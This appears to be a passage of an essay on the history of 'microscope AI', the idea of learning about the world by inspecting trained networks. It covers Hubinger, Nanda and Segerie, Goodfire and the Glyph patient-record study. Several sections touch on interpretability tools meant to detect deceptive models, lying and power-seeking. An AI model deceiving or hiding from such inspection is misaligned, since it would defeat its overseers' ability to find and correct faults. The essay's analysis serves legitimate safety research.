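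The circuits work later spread to language models. Amodei recalled in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that he and Olah decided to apply interpretability to language when they left OpenAI to start Anthropic. Their team soon found mechanisms for copying text and continuing patterns, but most neurons responded to a jumble of words and ideas.

Researchers made progress by training sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks that rewrite each representation as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Anthropic's researchers found more than 30 million features in the company's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts, in which case 30 million would be 3 percent of them. The researchers also traced circuits. When someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, one circuit leads from Dallas to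 Texas and another from Texas to Austin.

These discoveries are about how a model reasons rather than about the world, since the researchers already knew the capital of Texas. Other people who built on the circuits work were also interested in safety checks. The essay *Transparency and AGI safety* describes a hypothetical perfect microscope that could read all of a network's knowledge from its weights. Its example is an AI meant to run a paperclip factory. If people saw that it had been learning about biological weapons, they could decide not to let it run the factory.

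### One reason among nineteen

Neel Nanda's *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (March 2022) lists 19 arguments he had heard for why interpretability would reduce the risk of a catastrophe, several of them taken from Hubinger's post about Olah. The fifteenth is microscope AI, which Nanda summarizes in one sentence as a way to avoid deploying agents. People would train systems to do complex tasks, work out how the systems do them, and then do the tasks themselves.

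Nanda's version keeps the refusal to deploy agents but changes what people learn. In Hubinger's 2020 proposal, they learn facts from a predictive model, while in Nanda's version they learn a method from a system that performs a task. People can't use every method a network uses, because someone who knew how a network checks a million photographs an hour still couldn't check them that fast. Nanda's sentence also leaves out Hubinger's check for optimization.

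A small discussion group rated the 19 arguments and placed microscope AI 17th. Its top-rated argument was that interpretability speeds up other alignment research, followed by auditing models for deception and auditing in general. Nanda warned readers not to take these quick ratings seriously, but they are consistent with Olah's own order of importance in 2019, when he put microscopes last of four uses.

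Three months later, *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (Hubinger, 2022) arranged the goals of interpretability in eight levels. The first, "best-case inspection transparency", means that researchers can sometimes explain part of a finished model. At the highest level, tools have to work in the worst case, on deceptive models, and even when developers use the tools in training. Hubinger opened the post by writing that he could imagine feeling good about humanity's chances only if people had powerful tools for seeing what models are doing during training.

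The two steps of his 2020 proposal would require very different levels of transparency. Researchers only need to succeed sometimes to learn something new about a disease, so best-case transparency may be enough. To rule out optimization, they need tools that work in the worst case, possibly on a model that is trying to deceive them. If the levels are in the right order, people should be able to learn from models long before they can carry out the safety check, which is consistent with events since 2022.

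### Segerie's critique

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who taught courses on AI safety, criticized most of Nanda's list in August 2023. In *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability*, he argued that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it. He also worried that it would help developers build more powerful AI, the risk Olah had accepted in 2019.

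Segerie thought too many newcomers were choosing interpretability. At the end of one advanced training program in June 2023, 14 of the 16 research projects were about it. Interpretability hackathons run by Apart Research attracted about three times as many participants as its other hackathons. Segerie admitted that he had sent too many people into the field himself. This suggests that recruitment had succeeded, but Olah had hoped for neuroscientists and biologists, while Segerie described the typical recruit as someone with a background in mathematics or machine learning who was looking for a way to use it.

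Segerie gave microscope AI its own section and suggested that people could run such a model "only halfway". They would give it an input, record the values in its middle layers, and stop before it produced an output.

He began with Gwern's economic argument that agents will win. He argued that interpretability had been almost useless for discovering facts about the world. Like Filan, he pointed out that Go players learn from how programs play, not from the programs' weights. He also cited a study of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess. The researchers looked inside it for concepts that an existing chess engine already used and found no fundamentally new ones. He doubted that anyone could learn category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, by reverse engineering the brain of the mathematician Terence Tao.

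The AlphaZero study is weak evidence, because researchers who look only for known concepts are unlikely to find new ones. Schut and colleagues later found new chess concepts inside AlphaZero and taught them to human players, so reading a network for new knowledge isn't always too hard. Orgad and colleagues list this work among their examples of interpretability with concrete and well-tested results. However, the knowledge came from an agent rather than a predictive model.

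Segerie's most interesting objection was that discovery requires agency. People can already look up facts that are written on the internet. Facts that can't be learned from existing data have to be found by exploring or experimenting, and an AI that does this is an agent. The remaining facts are those that the data imply but nobody has noticed. Segerie thought that a model able to discover these through training alone might have to be more capable than a legendary mathematician, and would then be too dangerous.

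This may be true of new mathematics, but it's much less convincing for medicine. Suppose that 50 hospitals each treat 20 patients a year who once had a certain infection, and that the infection raises their chance of a relapse from 10 to 15 percent. Each hospital then sees about three relapses a year instead of two, which no doctor would notice. Over five years, the 50 hospitals treat 5,000 of these patients and see about 750 relapses instead of 500. A model trained on all the records wouldn't need to be brilliant to learn this, because it has far more data than any one doctor. People could then do the experiments themselves.

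Segerie concluded that microscope AI wasn't a promising way to reduce risk, though he said he was quite uncertain about his argument. His main complaint about interpretability was that it reinforces the belief that people must build powerful, dangerous AI and then align it. Here he partly agreed with Olah, who had objected in 2019 to a similar belief about agents.

Nanda later wrote that he largely agreed with the replies from Rohin Shah and Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher. In the discussion under Segerie's post, one person called interpretability the "clear best bet" for a principled understanding of deep learning. Another replied that anyone who wants that should work on theory directly. Neither point concerns whether people can learn about anything besides networks by studying them.

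This debate is good evidence of what people thought about microscope AI, but the idea's appearance on a list doesn't show that anyone did research on it. Microscope AI was a side issue for both sides. Segerie wanted people to leave interpretability for governance and other technical work, and he argued mainly against those who hoped to use interpretability to detect deception.

### How the name came to mean something broader

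A reader of Nanda's list later asked why it didn't mention that interpretability could "supercharge" the sciences by letting people extract what models have discovered. Olah's interview with 80,000 Hours had made the reader enthusiastic about this idea. Nanda replied that he would count it as microscope AI, though the difference might be a matter of wording. The reader hadn't recognized the idea in the list because Nanda's sentence on microscope AI was about avoiding agents.

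By 2025 the scientific use had become the definition for Sharkey and colleagues, a large group that includes researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and several universities. Their discussion of microscope AI was still there when the journal version appeared in September 2025. The meaning had changed as follows:

| Version | What people read | Check for optimization during training | What happens to agents |
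|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, 2019 | A predictive model | Not included | People use microscopes instead |
| Hubinger, 2020 | A predictive model | Required | People use microscopes instead |
| Nanda, 2022 | A system trained to do complex tasks | Not included | People avoid deploying them |
| Sharkey and colleagues, 2025 | Any model that has learned something useful | Not included | No restriction |

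Under the 2025 definition, a company can practice microscope AI while it builds and sells agents. The term now describes a scientific method, so some work called microscope AI falls outside most of the 2019 safety argument. The one remaining advantage is that people can test what they learn from inspecting a model before they rely on it.

The broader meaning also fits what researchers can do today. A biologist with a good model of proteins can look for interesting features, but nobody knows how to prove that a large network does no optimization.

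### Alzheimer's disease

Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, reported the best-known case in January 2026. It had studied a model built by another company, Prima Mente, and said it had found a new class of biomarkers (measurable signs of disease in the body) for Alzheimer's disease. The model was trained on epigenetic data, which describe chemical changes to DNA that affect how cells use their genes.

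Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* says that the researchers found the biomarkers by reverse engineering the model. It calls them the first major finding in the natural sciences that anyone has obtained from a foundation model in this way. (A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks.)

The company made these claims in an announcement of new investment. The announcement doesn't describe the steps of the analysis, give the number of patients or the accuracy of the biomarkers, or mention confirmation by an independent group. Readers need this information to judge whether the biomarkers reflect Alzheimer's disease or something else about the samples. For example, if a laboratory had stored the patients' samples longer than those of healthy people, a model could learn to detect the effects of storage. Interpreting the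 model correctly wouldn't reveal this mistake, but measuring the biomarkers in another laboratory's samples might.

Goodfire is clearer evidence that the idea has attracted money. The company describes its tools as microscopes for understanding what models learn about the world, and investors put $150 million into it at a valuation of $1.25 billion. It works on two of the four uses that Olah listed in 2019, scientific discovery and what it calls "intentional design", which closely resembles his "deliberate design". Goodfire cites the study of AlphaZero's chess concepts, which one of its founders coauthored, as its first proof of concept for scientific discovery.

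Goodfire wants to help developers understand, correct and monitor the models they deploy, and says it has used interpretability in training to halve a language model's rate of false statements. It isn't asking anyone to give up agents, so the investment supports reading models but not the plan to replace agents with it.

### Looking for signs of disease in patient records

Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Glyph*, describe a similar search in much more detail. They worked with the records of 41,628 patients who had undergone CT scans of the abdomen. Existing foundation models turned the scans, the radiologists' reports and the laboratory results into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent them. The search then had four main steps:

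1. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the embeddings of 14,652 patients at one site, which gave them 4,285 features.
2. They tested whether each feature was associated with each of 141 diagnoses made one to four years after the scan. That made 604,185 combinations.
3. They kept the 4,463 associations that passed a very strict statistical test. These involved 397 features, which the researchers tried to describe in medical terms.
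4. They tested the same associations in patients whose records they had not used to find them.

The test had to be strict because there were so many combinations. A result usually counts as significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong no more than 5 percent of the time. By that standard, about 30,000 of the 604,185 tests would pass even if no feature was related to any disease. The researchers therefore divided 5 percent by the number of tests, which lowered the threshold to about 1 in 12 million.

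Most of the associations held up in other patients:

| Group of patients | Associations tested | Associations reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Internal test group | 4,463 | 69.3% |
| Second site | 4,463 | 74.3% |
| Third site, in another state | 3,109 | 54.7% |

The third site had too few laboratory results, so the researchers tested only the features from scans and reports there.

One feature corresponds to cirrhosis of the liver and swollen veins. For each standard deviation increase in this feature's strength, a patient's odds of later getting liver cancer were 2.45 times as high. At that ratio, a 1 percent chance would rise to about 2.4 percent. In the other three groups of patients, the figure was between 1.64 and 2.55. Doctors already know that cirrhosis can lead to liver cancer, so this isn't a discovery, but a method that missed the link would be hard to trust.

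Other results may be new. Nearly half of the high-risk features from the scans did not appear consistently in radiologists' reports. The image model seems to represent signs of disease that radiologists miss or don't consider worth writing down, which is close to what Olah hoped to get from a microscope.

The researchers also compared their features with disease markers from 342,647 published papers, taking the ten best of each kind for every diagnosis. Of these top associations, 64.8 percent of those from Glyph held up in the other patients, compared with 41.2 percent of those from the literature.

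None of this proves that a feature causes a disease. All the patients had some reason for a scan, and hospitals sometimes record the wrong diagnosis. Some features detected tubes and drains, which are signs that a patient is already very ill. When the researchers adjusted for such factors, many associations weakened, and only four features remained broadly associated with several groups of diseases. The researchers offer their results as hypotheses. They ran the tests at all the sites themselves, but have released their software so that others can repeat the work.

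Glyph uses less of a network's knowledge than Olah had in mind. The networks supplied thousands of features to measure, and ordinary statistics then showed which ones were associated with later disease. Nobody had to work out how, or whether, a network connects an infection to a relapse. This may be why the method works on current models, since it requires meaningful features but not readable circuits.

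The study also has no check for optimization. Holland and colleagues used networks that others had already trained, so they couldn't have halted the training. The risk was probably small, because summarizing CT scans requires little planning.

### Where safety researchers put their effort

AI safety groups mostly want to use interpretability to inspect systems that people will deploy. In his essay, Amodei set a goal for Anthropic of using interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He compared this to an MRI scan. Doctors scan a patient to diagnose a disease, treat it and scan again, and developers would find and fix lying, power-seeking and other faults in models the same way.

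He thought interpretability would probably reach that goal within five to ten years. But he thought AI systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive in 2026 or 2027, so he described a race between understanding models and making them more capable. Like Olah in 2019, he urged neuroscientists to join the field because they could collect data from artificial networks much more easily than from brains.

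Amodei mentioned scientific discovery only briefly. He noted that models predict DNA and protein sequences well without giving people much biological insight, and that recent research had shown interpretability could help. Most of the essay concerns deception, misuse and the need to explain important decisions, as the law requires in mortgage lending.

Olah had hoped that developers with a large lead would be able to rely on microscope AI. Amodei argued that limits on chip exports to China could give democratic countries a lead of one or two years, and that they could use part of it to work on interpretability before building truly powerful AI. Both men wanted to use a lead to gain time, but Amodei wanted to use that time to prepare for deploying autonomous systems.

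In 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind switched from trying to reverse engineer networks as completely as possible to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. Researchers start from a safety problem, choose a measurable task that stands in for it, and judge their methods by how well they do on that task. For instance, they might give a model a secret, as in the auditing game, and count how often each method uncovers it.

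This change makes progress easier to measure. Sharkey and colleagues had acknowledged in 2025 that few interpretability tools were yet making the leading AI systems safer. But the change is a setback for Hubinger's version of microscope AI, which needs a nearly complete understanding of a network to rule out optimization. It matters less for scientific discovery, where researchers can measure success by how many findings hold up in new data.

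*Understanding AI from the Inside* divides current research into six orientations. One is pragmatic, and another is the ambitious search for complete understanding. The other four study how models develop during training, what causes their behavior, whether models can interpret themselves, and how to automate the work. None of the six is defined by learning about the world from models. Orgad and colleagues want researchers to judge interpretability by the human decisions it leads to. This sounds like microscope AI, but the insights in their definition are about the AI model rather than the world.

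No large AI laboratory has publicly chosen to build microscopes instead of agents. LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025, is working on a non-agentic system called Scientist AI. But people would use that system for its answers, so it is closer to an oracle than to a microscope.
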